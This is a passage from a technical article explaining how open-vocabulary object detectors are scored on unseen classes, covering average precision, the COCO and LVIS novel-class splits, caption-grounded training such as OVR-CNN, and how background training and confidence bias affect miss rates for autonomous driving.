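# Auditing how vision models detect unseen object classes in safety-critical perception

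## How detectors are scored on classes they were not labelled for

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes around the objects in it, each with a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. Engineers use detectors in cars, traffic monitoring, video surveillance and factory inspection. To train one, they normally need images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and named it. This labelling is slow and expensive, so the list of classes stays short. COCO (Common Objects in Context), a set of everyday photographs that researchers often use to compare detectors, has boxes for 80 classes.

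A car whose camera feeds such a detector might encounter a mattress lying in the lane, even though no one boxed a mattress in the training images. A conventional detector cannot output "mattress", so it will either miss the object or label it as one of its 80 classes. With an open-vocabulary detector, an engineer can add "mattress" to the class list, the set of names the detector receives at test time, without drawing any boxes. The model turns each image region and each class name into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training brings the embedding of an object's picture close to the embedding of its name, and the model then gives each region the class name with the nearest embedding.

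Researchers test whether a detector can find classes it was not labelled for by taking a dataset in which every class has boxes, deleting the boxes of some classes before training, and measuring how well the detector finds those classes afterwards. The classes that lose their boxes are called novel classes, and the rest are base classes. The scoring rule and whatever else the detector saw in training determine how far a good score on novel classes is evidence that it would find an unlabelled object such as a mattress.

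### From boxes to average precision

A detector's box rarely matches a human annotator's exactly, so the scorer needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the annotator's box around the mattress is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels. Together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

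The scorer picks an IoU threshold, often 0.5, and goes through the boxes one class at a time. *Zero-Shot Object Detection* (Bansal, Sikka and colleagues, 2018) gives the common matching rule. A box is a true positive if its IoU with a real object exceeds the threshold and no higher-confidence box already matches that object. Every other box is a false positive, including a second box on an already matched object.

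Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects matched by a true positive. Both depend on the confidence threshold, below which a deployed system discards boxes. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. The miss rate, which matters most to the car's occupants, is 1 minus recall at the threshold the system uses.

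Average precision (AP) does away with the choice of a threshold by running through all of them. Suppose the test images contain four mattresses and the detector returns five boxes with that name, here in order of confidence:

| Rank | Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | false positive (a sheet of cardboard) | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
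| 3 | 0.70 | true positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | false positive (second box on one mattress) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.10 | true positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve after smoothing, which replaces the precision at each level of recall with the best precision reached at that recall or any higher one. The smoothed precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.25, 0.67 from there to 0.50, and 0.60 from there to 0.75. No box covers the fourth mattress, so precision counts as zero over the last quarter of the curve.

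AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.57

Programs calculate the area under the curve in slightly different ways. Padilla, Netto and da Silva note in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that two methods of interpolating the curve are in use and give different results. According to the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the COCO default samples the curve at 101 evenly spaced recall levels. For the five boxes above, that gives 0.571 instead of 0.567.

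mAP is the mean of AP over classes. If the same detector has an AP of 0.80 on traffic cones and 0.10 on ladders, its mAP over the three classes is 0.49. Novel AP is mAP over the novel classes alone, and papers usually print it as a percentage. Papers also differ in how tightly a box must fit. Many COCO results for novel classes use an IoU threshold of 0.5. LVIS has a larger set of classes, and its results average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, of which the shifted mattress box would pass only four. A novel AP of 25 on one benchmark is therefore not directly comparable to a novel AP of 25 on the other.

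The worked example also shows how poorly AP can reflect what a car does. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, the car keeps the first three boxes and misses two of the four mattresses. The fifth box, at a confidence of 0.10, never triggers a warning or braking, yet it contributes 0.15 of the 0.57 AP. Low-confidence boxes can also raise AP on real benchmarks. In *LVIS*, the paper that introduced the dataset, Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019) lowered an ordinary detector's minimum confidence from 0.05 to 0.001. Its AP rose from 15.7 to 20.8, and its AP on rare classes rose from 0.8 to 3.3.

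Some papers report recall instead, counting only the K most confident boxes in each image. Recall can rank detectors differently from mAP. On novel COCO classes, one of the detectors that Bansal and colleagues built reached a recall of 27.2% with 100 boxes per image and an mAP of 0.54%. Another had a lower recall, 24.4%, but a higher mAP, 0.70%. A hundred boxes per image will cover a fair number of objects but also produce a great many false alarms, which recall at K does not penalize.

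### Five settings that share a vocabulary

The word "novel" also covers several different tests, which vary in what the training data contain and in what counts as a right answer. Their names are more similar than the tests themselves. The survey *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) formally defines several of them. The table adds the two older settings in which the test contains no novel classes.

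| Setting | Boxes in training | Other training material | Right answer at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supervised | for every class | none needed | a box and name for each object of the training classes |
| Weakly supervised | none | image-level labels, or captions turned into labels, for a list fixed in advance | a box and name for each object on that list |
| Zero-shot | base classes only | word embeddings learned from text | a box and name for objects of the novel classes |
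| Open-vocabulary | base classes only | captions, image–text pairs, or a model trained on them | a box and name for base and novel objects, from any list of names |
| Open-set | base classes only | none | the right name for base objects, "unknown" for all others |

Zareian, Dela Rosa and colleagues (2020) proposed the open-vocabulary setting for detection in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detection Using Captions* and compared several of these approaches on the same COCO classes. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a fully supervised detector reached an mAP of 54.5 on the 48 base classes. On the 17 novel classes, the best earlier zero-shot detector in the comparison reached 10.0, and their own detector, which learned from captions first and boxes second, reached 27.5. They considered the zero-shot constraint unnecessarily harsh because it makes a detector guess what an object looks like from its name alone,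 even though captioned images are plentiful and inexpensive. This is a fair engineering argument, but dropping the constraint changes the test from one of inferring what objects absent from training look like to one of locating objects that the training data may well have shown and named.

Those two scores come from a test in which the class list held only the 17 novel names. A car's detector needs the base names on the list too, and it can then mislabel a novel object as a base class. With all 65 names on the list (the "generalized" setting), the caption-trained detector fell from 27.5 to 22.8 on the novel classes and the zero-shot detector from 10.0 to 4.1. The two weakly supervised detectors in the comparison, which always work with the full list, scored about 20. In this setting, training on captions plus boxes beats training on captions alone by about three points on the novel classes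 and by much more on the base classes. Weakly supervised training has trouble locating objects because a label such as "dog" may refer to any part of the image.

Unlike all of these, open-set detection does not require the detector to name the object. If the detector boxes the mattress and marks it "unknown", it has succeeded, and that may be enough for a car that has to brake or steer. An open-vocabulary test has no "unknown" answer. Every object it scores belongs to a class on the list, so it does not measure open-set errors, in which the detector gives a listed name to an object whose true class is missing from the list.

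Papers use "open-vocabulary" and "zero-shot" loosely, so an auditor should look for the definitions in each one. In *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*, Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) call a detector open-vocabulary even when training and test classes overlap. They reserve "zero-shot" for classes that had no boxes in training, even if the captions mentioned them. Under the definitions in the table above, their zero-shot results are open-vocabulary results. As they make clear, their headline COCO figure, an AP of 43.5, is not a result on novel classes under either usage, because most COCO classes had boxes in their training data.

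### The COCO split: 48 base classes, 17 novel

Bansal and colleagues created the split that most COCO results use. They excluded 15 of the 80 classes because they lacked a word embedding or an entry in WordNet, a lexical database of English. They grouped the remaining class names into ten clusters by the similarity of their word embeddings, then randomly picked 80% of each cluster as base classes and used the rest as novel classes. The 17 novel classes include bus, elephant, cat, umbrella and scissors.

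Drawing novel classes from every cluster tends to leave each one with related base classes, which affect how well it is detected. Cat, an easy class for ordinary detectors, scored poorly in one of their models, and they attributed this to a shortage of related classes in training. When they added training boxes from another dataset, covering 330 further classes but none of the novel ones, cat became one of the best. A single average over the 17 novel classes therefore combines classes that differ in how novel they are. *Polarity Loss for Zero-shot Object Detection* (2018) objected that the novel set contains no class from COCO's "outdoor" group, and proposed a split with 65 base and 15 novel classes that takes novel classes from every group.

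Different users of the split withhold different data from training. Bansal and colleagues removed every training image that contained a novel object, which left 73,774 images. They did this because a detector learns what background looks like from regions without a box, so it would learn from an unboxed cat that cats are background. *Frustratingly Simple but Effective Zero-shot Detection and Segmentation* (2023) still follows that practice.

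Zareian and colleagues kept the split of 48 base and 17 novel classes but deleted only the boxes of classes outside the base set, along with any image that then had no boxes. This left 107,761 of COCO's 118,287 training images, in which unboxed cats and buses are still visible. In the main experiment, the detector first learns from COCO Captions, which has five written descriptions of each of the same photographs, and Zareian and colleagues state that the captions' vocabulary includes all the novel classes. In the version of the split that open-vocabulary work adopted from them, the novel classes therefore have no boxes in training but still appear in the images and captions.

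The remaining pictures help, but they also bring back the danger that worried Bansal and colleagues. Zareian and colleagues dealt with it by giving background regions less weight in training, a fifth of the normal weight in most of their experiments. They found that this significantly improved detection of the novel classes and slightly worsened detection of the base classes.

### The LVIS split: 337 rare classes held out

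LVIS offers many more than seventeen classes. To build it, Gupta and colleagues relabelled the COCO photographs with over a thousand classes of everyday things. They grouped the classes by the number of training images in which each appears: rare (1 to 10 images), common (11 to 100) and frequent (more than 100). *MosaicFusion* (2023) describes version 1.0 as having 1,203 classes (337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent), with about 100,000 training images and 19,800 validation images.

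Gu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation*, turned this into a test for novel classes. The 866 common and frequent classes serve as base classes and the 337 rare ones as novel classes. Training may not use the boxes or outlines of rare objects. The main result is the mean AP over the rare classes (APr).

Photographs that contain unlabelled novel objects stay in the training set, and the detector of Gu and colleagues can learn from them. It proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object. During training, the cut-out regions go to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and the detector learns to reproduce CLIP's embedding of each region. Gu and colleagues note that some of these regions may contain novel objects, so the detector can learn from a picture of a rare object even though nobody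 drew a box around it. The detector receives the names of the novel classes only at test time, but those names may already have appeared in CLIP's training texts. "Rare" here means rare among the COCO photographs, so an object that appears in only five of them may still be common on the web.

Minderer and colleagues filtered their training data more strictly than the split requires. They deleted every box whose label matched a rare LVIS name from all their detection training datasets, and removed copies of the COCO and LVIS test and validation images. However, their model had first been trained on 3.6 billion image–text pairs, and in a related experiment with held-out COCO classes they say they left this stage unchanged. Whether classes that may have appeared in those pairs should still be called "novel" depends on the evidence on leakage.

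Gu and colleagues also measured how much the missing boxes affect the detector's first step, locating objects. They trained the box-proposing part once with base classes only and once with all classes. With 100 proposals per image, its average recall on rare classes was 39.3 without their boxes and 41.1 with them. On this dataset, most of the difficulty of locating rare objects therefore comes from something other than the withheld boxes. Even with the boxes, recall was far below the maximum of 100, which is a concern for driving, where a missed object may be in the road.

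### What an average does with a single miss

Novel AP gives every class the same weight, so buses and scissors each contribute one seventeenth of the score on the COCO split. Bansal and colleagues found bus among the best of their novel classes and scissors among the worst, so their average, if anything, understated how well the detectors would serve a driver. The average can just as easily overstate it, because a detector that never finds one of the 17 classes loses at most 5.9 points of novel AP out of 100. On LVIS, the loss is at most 0.3 points if all 337 rare classes occur in the test images. One of the detectors that Bansal and colleagues tested identified no zebras correctly and reported cattle or horses instead.

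An auditor might then ask for the AP of the one class that matters, but that figure is unstable for rare classes with very few test examples. Gupta and colleagues give this as one reason the LVIS challenge server was designed to return only the overall average. Averaging over many classes removes the instability, which suits the benchmark's purpose of ranking research methods.

Detecting buses reliably does not make up for hitting the mattress. Missing an object in one image does not necessarily cause a collision, since the object appears in many successive frames and the car may carry other sensors. But successive frames look much alike, so a detector that misses the mattress in one may well miss it in the next. Novel AP is at best indirect evidence for a safety case, which needs the miss rate for objects that matter, at the confidence threshold in use and in the places where the car drives.

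Researchers disagree about how good this evidence is. The most favourable view is that novel AP shows useful generalisation, because the detector finds objects that nobody boxed in the training data, and that ability is valuable on a road. A more cautious view is that novel AP would show this if researchers fixed the evaluation, starting with the splits and the metric. Sceptics hold that no score over a list of class names can establish safety, because an object in the lane may not be on the list.

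## The case for learning object names from captions

Zareian and colleagues argue that a detector can be expected to find a mattress even if nobody has drawn boxes around mattresses in its training data. They start with the effort of labelling. The datasets they considered covered at most about 600 classes, and each class needs thousands of boxes. They estimated that going from 600 classes to 60,000 would take 100 times the resources. People, by contrast, learn what things look like and what they are called by looking around and listening to others. Drawing boxes does not come naturally, but a person who has practised on a few kinds of object can do it for almost any other.

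Zareian and colleagues therefore split detection into two skills and teach each with a different kind of data. The model learns recognition, or matching a region to a name, from captions, which use a wide vocabulary. It learns localisation, or finding where an object begins and ends, from boxes on a few base classes. For this to work, captions must contain enough information to link a word to the right part of a picture, even though they don't give positions. The ability to draw a tight box must also carry over from the base classes to other kinds of objects.

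Earlier zero-shot detectors learned recognition from the boxed classes as well. They fitted a projection, a matrix that turns a region's image features into an embedding of the same length as a word's. Many projections fit the 48 base names equally well, and most of them will put an unfamiliar object in the wrong part of the embedding space. When the class list included both base and novel names, the best zero-shot detector in the comparison scored 35.9 on base classes and 4.1 on novel ones. Zareian and colleagues tried to close this gap by learning the projection from captions before using any boxes.

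### Matching words to regions

Their detector, OVR-CNN, first trains on images and captions alone. An image network, ResNet-50, divides the picture into a grid of 32 × 32 pixel cells and computes features for each. A picture of 640 by 480 pixels gives 20 × 15 = 300 cells, which serve as the regions at this stage. The projection turns the features of region i into an embedding rᵢ. Each word j in the caption has an embedding wⱼ from BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text, and these word embeddings stay fixed. The dot product rᵢ · wⱼ, which multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and sums the results, measures how well the region matches the word.

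Nobody has marked which region a word refers to, so the model spreads each word over all the regions and gives better matches more weight:

a(i, j) = exp(rᵢ · wⱼ) / Σₖ exp(rₖ · wⱼ)

The sum runs over all regions k, so the weights for one word add up to 1. Researchers call this soft attention, as opposed to a hard choice of a single region. Averaging the weighted matches over the caption's n words gives the grounding score, which measures how well caption C describes image I:

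score(I, C) = (1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ a(i, j) (rᵢ · wⱼ)

Take a photograph with the caption "a mattress on a truck". To keep the sums short, suppose it has only two regions, one showing the mattress and one showing the truck, and count only the two nouns. Partway through training, the dot products might look like this:

| Word | Match with mattress region | Match with truck region | Weights | Weighted match |
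|---|---|---|---|---|
| mattress | 2 | 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0 = 1.76 |
| truck | 1 | 3 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 3 = 2.76 |

The grounding score is (1.76 + 2.76) / 2 = 2.26.

A high score means little on its own, because the model could simply raise the score of every pairing. Training therefore compares the true caption with the captions of the other images in the same batch, which holds 64 pairs in these experiments. The contrastive loss for an image is

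loss(I) = −log [ exp score(I, C) / Σ exp score(I, C′) ]

where the sum runs over every caption C′ in the batch, including the true one. A matching loss compares each caption with all the images. Suppose the only other caption in the batch is "a cat on a sofa" and it scores 0.37 with the mattress photograph. The true caption's share is then exp(2.26) / (exp(2.26) + exp(0.37)) = 0.87, and the loss is −log 0.87 = 0.14.

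Training reduces the loss further by moving the embedding of the mattress region towards "mattress" and away from words in the wrong captions. In a single photograph, "mattress" could just as well refer to the truck, but this ambiguity should disappear over many photographs because most pictures whose captions mention a mattress contain no truck.

The model can also do well on this task without learning every word. If both dot products for "mattress" were 0, the score would drop to 1.38, but the true caption would still get a share of 0.73 because "truck" alone distinguishes the two captions. Zareian and colleagues expected this problem and added a masked-word task. They hide each word of a caption with a probability of 13.5%, and the model predicts the hidden words from the remaining ones and the image. To fill the gap in "a … on a truck", it needs information about the mattress. In another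 task, the model predicts whether an image and a caption belong together.

### From captions to a detector

After this stage, the model can link words to coarse image cells but cannot draw boxes. Zareian and colleagues transfer the image network and the projection to Faster R-CNN, a standard two-step detector. A region proposal network suggests boxes that may contain an object of any kind and gives each an objectness score. A classification head then assigns a class to each box, while a parallel branch adjusts the box's edges.

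They train this detector on the boxes of the 48 base classes. The proposal network and the branch that adjusts boxes start from scratch, and the later layers of the image network continue to learn. The projection and the word embeddings stay frozen, so that training on 48 names cannot overwrite what the captions taught. For a proposal with embedding r, the probability of class k is

p(k) = exp(r · wₖ) / (1 + Σₘ exp(r · wₘ))

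where the sum runs over all names m on the class list. The 1 stands for background, whose embedding consists entirely of zeros. Its dot product with any region is 0, and exp(0) = 1. During training, the list holds only the base names, and the novel names join it at test time.

### What the COCO results support

OVR-CNN's novel AP of 27.5, against 10.0 for the best zero-shot detector, came with a base AP of 46.8, which is 7.7 points below full supervision. Zareian and colleagues acknowledge that no earlier method had the same training data, so none of the comparisons is entirely fair. (With captions collected automatically from the web, OVR-CNN's novel AP was 16.7.)

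A closer comparison is with detectors that combine image-level labels with boxes for the base classes. With all 65 names on the list, the best of these had a novel AP of 22.6, almost the same as OVR-CNN's 22.8. Most of the improvement over zero-shot detection therefore seems to come from having some label for the novel classes, and less from the way OVR-CNN uses it. OVR-CNN does much better on the base classes, with an AP of 46.0 against 27.8. Unlike those detectors, it also does not need the novel names before training, which is a considerable practical advantage for an engineer who thinks of mattresses only after the car is on sale.

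To see which parts of the method matter, Zareian and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version of OVR-CNN | Novel AP | Base AP |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.5 | 46.8 |
| No caption training | 4.4 | 25.2 |
| Caption training without the grounding losses | 4.6 | 25.9 |
| Image network transferred, projection not | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| No masked-word or image–caption matching task | 26.0 | 45.6 |
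| Projection not frozen | 23.4 | 47.0 |

Caption training helps little unless it includes the grounding losses and the detector inherits the projection. Leaving the projection unfrozen gains 0.2 points on the base classes but loses 4.1 on the novel ones, which is expected if the detector specialises in the names it has boxes for. The masked-word and matching tasks together add only 1.5 points of novel AP, so the risk of skipping words appears small here. But the novel COCO classes are everyday objects such as cats and buses. The contrastive loss has fewer examples to work with when a word is rare in the captions, and the results do not show how well the model learns such words.

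Bravo, Mittal and Brox (2022), in *Localized Vision-Language Matching for Open-vocabulary Object Detection*, reimplemented OVR-CNN and got a novel AP of 25.6, slightly below the published figure. They then built a modified version, LocOv, whose novel AP was 1.9 when trained on captions alone, 0.3 on boxes alone, and about 30 on both. This is good evidence that the two kinds of data complement each other, as Zareian and colleagues had argued. LocOv also reached a base AP of 53.4, so learning from captions need not reduce accuracy on the base classes by much.

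The same experiments give some indication of whether localisation carries over to novel classes. Bravo and colleagues report AP both at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and averaged over the ten thresholds used for LVIS, which rewards tighter boxes. Under the stricter measure, LocOv's base AP falls from 53.4 to 33.5 and its novel AP from 30.1 to 17.2, so it keeps 63% of its score on base classes and 57% on novel ones. Its boxes on novel objects therefore appear to be only somewhat looser than its boxes on familiar ones. This applies to the objects LocOv finds and is little evidence about those it misses.

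Captions also show fairly well which region a word refers to, if the regions are sensible. OVR-CNN's grid cells cut through objects, so Bravo and colleagues added boxes from a separate network trained to find objects of any class. Novel AP was 27.1 with 200 grid cells per image, 25.7 with 200 boxes, and 30.1 with 100 of each. They then replaced the proposed boxes with human-drawn ones around base and novel objects, which no real open-vocabulary detector could have. Novel AP rose only to 31.6. Better regions during caption training would therefore raise it little further, so most of the remaining error must have another cause.

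LocOv often confuses cats with dogs and knives with forks, partly because of the captions it learns from. Bravo and colleagues explain that such words can replace each other in a caption, and that knives and forks often appear in the same picture, so the caption does not show which is which. In driving, confusing a cat with a dog would matter little because the car would brake for either, but confusing a cardboard box with a concrete block could be dangerous.

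The results also depend heavily on the choice of classes. Bravo and colleagues repeated the comparison on Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset with 2,260 much finer classes, many of them rare, in which "kite" and "kites" count as different classes. OVR-CNN scored a novel AP of 1.3 and LocOv scored 1.4. Their base-class scores were only slightly higher, at 2.1 and 2.3, so the missing boxes cannot be the main reason for the low novel scores. Still, a detector that accepts any name is less useful in a car if it can reliably tell apart only a few dozen common classes.

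### Unlabelled objects become background

The method's main internal weakness is in the second stage of training, which treats the unboxed cats and buses in the COCO photographs as background. Training penalises the proposal network for giving a bus a high objectness score and the classification head for giving it any name, but at test time the detector has to find and name buses.

In the formula for p(k), the background's share is 1 / (1 + Σₘ exp(r · wₘ)), so training on a background proposal can raise that share only by lowering the region's dot products with the base names. "Mattress" is not on the list during training, so an unlabelled mattress's match with that word is not lowered directly. But if "bed" is a base class, lowering the region's match with "bed" will probably weaken its match with "mattress" too, because the two words have similar embeddings.

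Researchers noticed the difficulty before OVR-CNN. Bansal and colleagues tried a single fixed embedding for background and a scheme that repeatedly reassigns background regions to several possible classes. In the comparison by Zareian and colleagues, the fixed embedding scored 0.70 on novel classes and the reassignment scheme 0.27, both too low to draw much of a conclusion. *Polarity Loss for Zero-shot Object Detection*, the source of the 10.0, changes the training loss to push the score of the right class well above the others. For a background region, which has no right class, the loss pushes all the scores towards zero. This is meant to separate background from unfamiliar objects, but it can work only if the training data do not present unfamiliar objects as background.

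OVR-CNN's all-zero background embedding is a partial remedy. Zareian and colleagues found that it works better than an embedding learned during training. A learned embedding pushes every unlabelled region, including those with novel objects, towards an arbitrary place among the word embeddings. *Frustratingly Simple but Effective Zero-shot Detection and Segmentation* reports the opposite: learned background embeddings did better on novel classes than fixed ones. The two findings are probably compatible, because the zero-shot training images contain no novel objects that a learned background embedding could be trained to match. An auditor who reads that a detector "learns its background" should ask whether the training images contain unlabelled objects from the classes that matter for safety.

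The other remedy is to give background proposals less weight in the classification loss, a fifth of normal in the full method. For versions without a frozen, pretrained projection, the best weight was 0, so the classification head was never trained to reject background. This probably explains why, in the table above, removing caption training also cuts base AP from 46.8 to 25.2, even though the base classes have boxes. Bravo and colleagues trained a similar detector without captions that had a base AP of 53.4, but its novel AP was only 0.3, compared with 4.4 for the captionless version in the table. The two detectors differ in other ways, but the results fit a trade-off between rejecting background and keeping unfamiliar objects.

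The reduced weight applies only to the classification head. The proposal network is still trained to treat all unlabelled objects as background, which makes its objectness scores less reliable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Hierarchical Consistency and Unbiased Objectness for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, tested this on COCO by training on half of the classes and examining proposals for the other half. Informative objectness scores would be higher for boxes that fit an object more closely, but the rank correlation between score and IoU was close to zero, at 0.038 with one half held out and 0.002 with the other. A small addition to CLIP, trained on the same kind of boxes, reached 0.473 and 0.449 on these proposals, so it was possible to estimate how well the boxes fit.

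This result is compatible with that of Gu and colleagues, who found that withholding the boxes of rare LVIS classes hardly reduced the recall of their proposal network. They measured whether any of 100 proposals covers the object, while Lee and colleagues measured whether the best-fitting proposals rank highest. A network can propose a good box for a mattress and still rank it low. Recall at 100 proposals is therefore only an upper limit on what a car's detector can find, because later steps discard boxes with low scores.

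### The right name with too little confidence

Background training can thus make a detector's confidence too low to report an object, even when it picks the right name. Suppose a proposal covers a mattress, the class list contains "mattress" and "truck", and the dot products are 2 and 0. The probability of "mattress" is exp(2) / (1 + exp(2) + exp(0)) = 0.79. If background training has lowered both dot products by 2, the probability is exp(0) / (1 + exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 0.47. "Mattress" still scores higher than "truck", but a car with a confidence threshold of 0.5 now ignores the box.

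Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OV-DQUO*, measured how much this kind of error costs in a newer type of detector. In this design, a frozen copy of CLIP names the boxes, and the detector supplies the boxes together with an estimate of how well each one fits. The final confidence is the product of the two. In one of their examples, the detector gave a person, a base class, a confidence of 0.75 and an umbrella, a novel class, only 0.25. CLIP gave both 0.99. They then replaced parts of the detector's output with the correct answers and recorded novel AP on COCO:

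| Boxes | Confidence | Novel AP |
|---|---|---|
| from the detector | from the detector | 41.5 |
| from the detector | adjusted by IoU with the true boxes | 59.1 |
| drawn by people | from CLIP | 74.1 |

Correcting the confidence adds 17.6 points without moving any boxes. Perfect boxes add another 15.0, and the remaining 25.9 points come from errors that CLIP makes even with perfect boxes. On this evidence, poor ranking of boxes hurts the detector at least as much as poor placement.

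However, the 17.6 points overstate the bias against novel classes. The correction uses the true boxes, so it also removes the confidence of every box that covers only background. This would raise the score on base classes too, because no detector ranks its boxes perfectly. The actual remedies Wang and colleagues tried recovered 3.9 points.

In another respect, novel AP understates the problem. The AP of a class depends only on the order of the boxes that carry its name. If a detector halved the confidence of every "umbrella" box, true and false alike, the AP for umbrellas would stay the same, but a car with a fixed confidence threshold would miss many more of them. The bias lowers AP only where a false "umbrella" box outranks a real umbrella. A detector with a respectable novel AP can therefore have a much higher miss rate on novel classes than on base classes. An auditor can check this by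 comparing the two miss rates at the threshold in use, which requires labelled test images of both kinds of class but no access to the training data. Lower thresholds for novel classes might help, but they would cause more false alarms, and there are no test images for choosing the threshold of a class that nobody anticipated.

*Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) reports that confidence also rises with object size in all three detectors it examines. On LVIS, the correlation between size and confidence was 0.491 for rare classes, 0.351 for common classes and 0.386 for frequent ones. The paper suggests that the correlation is strongest for rare classes because CLIP's training data contained fewer examples of them, which is plausible, but a correlation cannot establish it. Small objects are also harder to recognise, so some loss of confidence is justified.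 Low confidence in small, rare objects is still a problem for a car, because an obstacle such as a mattress looks smallest when it is far away and the car has plenty of room to stop.

### Attempts to keep unlabelled objects out of the background

If treating unlabelled objects as background does harm, the obvious remedy is to find them during training and treat them as objects. Wang and colleagues find them with a separate detector that looks for objects of any class. Because nobody knows the right names, they pair the detected boxes with the text "a photo of an object" and train their own detector to match the two. This raised novel AP on COCO from 41.7 to 43.3. Training the detector further to distinguish these objects from badly placed boxes around them raised AP to 45.0, and using CLIP's scores as well when selecting proposals raised it to 45.6.

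Wang and colleagues found a limit to this approach when they repeated the search for unlabelled objects, each time starting from the improved detector. The third round found more objects than the second, raising recall from 86.5 to 87.1, but novel AP fell from 45.0 to 44.8. They attribute the drop to mistaken boxes among the new ones.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *NoOVD*, address both of the places where training treats novel objects as background. They start from detectors built on a frozen copy of CLIP, and they change training as follows:

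- An existing proposal network, trained on base classes, suggests boxes in each training image.
- CLIP compares each box with 30 general descriptions of objects, such as "This is an object, specifically a plant", and 30 descriptions of background, such as "This is part of the ground".
- The 100 boxes that look most like objects, leaving out those on base classes, count as possible novel objects.
- An additional loss keeps the detector's features for these boxes close to CLIP's own features, so that training does not pull them towards background.

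At test time, the detector averages the proposal network's objectness score with CLIP's score for whether the box contains an object. Only the 1,000 highest-scoring proposals reach the classification head, so without CLIP's score, a novel object with a low objectness score might never reach it.

On LVIS, with CLIPSelf as the starting detector, AP on rare classes rose by 2.8 or 2.9 points, depending on model size. For the smaller model, it rose from 25.4 to 28.3 with both changes, to 26.7 with only the new test-time score, and to 27.5 with only the new training. Both places Zhang and colleagues identified therefore contribute to the problem, and part of the loss can be recovered without retraining the detector.

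The COCO results are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues report gains of 1.6 to 2.5 points in novel AP over their own reruns of the starting detectors, but those reruns scored 0.8 to 1.8 points below the published results. The gains over the published results are only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Zhang and colleagues blame COCO's incomplete labels, because correct detections of unlabelled objects count as false positives. That may be part of the reason, but the weaker reruns make it hard to tell how large the benefit is.

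Lee and colleagues instead use CLIP to assign novel names to unlabelled objects before training. They cite an earlier finding that 76% of the boxes CLIP labels on COCO are background. To reduce these errors, they compare CLIP's predictions at several levels of detail. A box that fits a dog well should match "dog", a broader category and particular breeds, while predictions for background tend to be inconsistent. This check alone raised novel AP from 32.2 to 37.8. Replacing the uninformative objectness scores alone raised it to 33.9, and both changes together raised it to 38.9. In this detector, wrong names in the training labels did more damage than the objectness scores, despite the near-zero correlations for objectness.

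The method of Lee and colleagues needs the novel names before training, so it cannot help with a mattress that nobody thought to list. The methods of Wang and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues use general descriptions of objects instead, which could help with a mattress in the training images even if the engineer adds its name years later. Until then, the detector has no correct name to give the mattress.

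## The case for scaling up with image labels and web data

The remedies in the previous section make better use of photographs that already have boxes. Other researchers would rather add photographs that have only tags or captions. Tagging a picture "mattress" is quicker than drawing boxes in it, and web images often come with captions. *Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision* (Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues, 2022) compares LVIS, a detection dataset with about 120,000 images and just over a thousand classes, with ImageNet, a collection of 14 million tagged photographs covering 21,000 classes. If detectors could learn from tags and captions nearly as well as from boxes, the gap between novel and base classes should close as the data grow.

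The methods differ mainly in how they make up for the positions that tags and captions lack.

### Learning boxes from tags alone

The oldest approach, multiple-instance learning, treats an image as a bag of regions. At least one region shows a person if the image is tagged "person", and none does if it isn't. Early versions alternated between picking the region that looked most like a person and updating the model of a person's appearance, so a bad first pick could reinforce itself. *Weakly Supervised Deep Detection Networks* (Bilen and Vedaldi, 2015) replaced the alternation with a network, WSDDN, that classifies regions in one branch and selects them in another. Both branches train together on image tags, and a separate program proposes the regions without using class information.

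For region r and class c, the two branches compute scores a(r, c) and b(r, c), which the network converts into shares:

p(r, c) = exp a(r, c) / Σₖ exp a(r, k)

q(r, c) = exp b(r, c) / Σₛ exp b(s, c)

The sum in p runs over classes k, so p compares "person" with "bus" for one region. The sum in q runs over regions s, so q compares the face, the body and the pavement as places to look for a person. The score of the whole image for class c is

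y(c) = Σᵣ p(r, c) q(r, c)

and the loss adds up −log y(c) for each class in the image's tags and −log(1 − y(c)) for each class that is not.

This loss has no term for the edges of an object. For a given class, the values of q add up to 1, so y is a weighted average of p and is highest when all the weight goes to the region with the highest p. Suppose p for "person" is 0.95 on a cyclist's face and 0.70 on the whole cyclist, because the larger region also contains a bicycle. The loss is −log 0.70 = 0.36 with all the weight on the whole cyclist and −log 0.95 = 0.05 with all of it on the face, so training favours the face.

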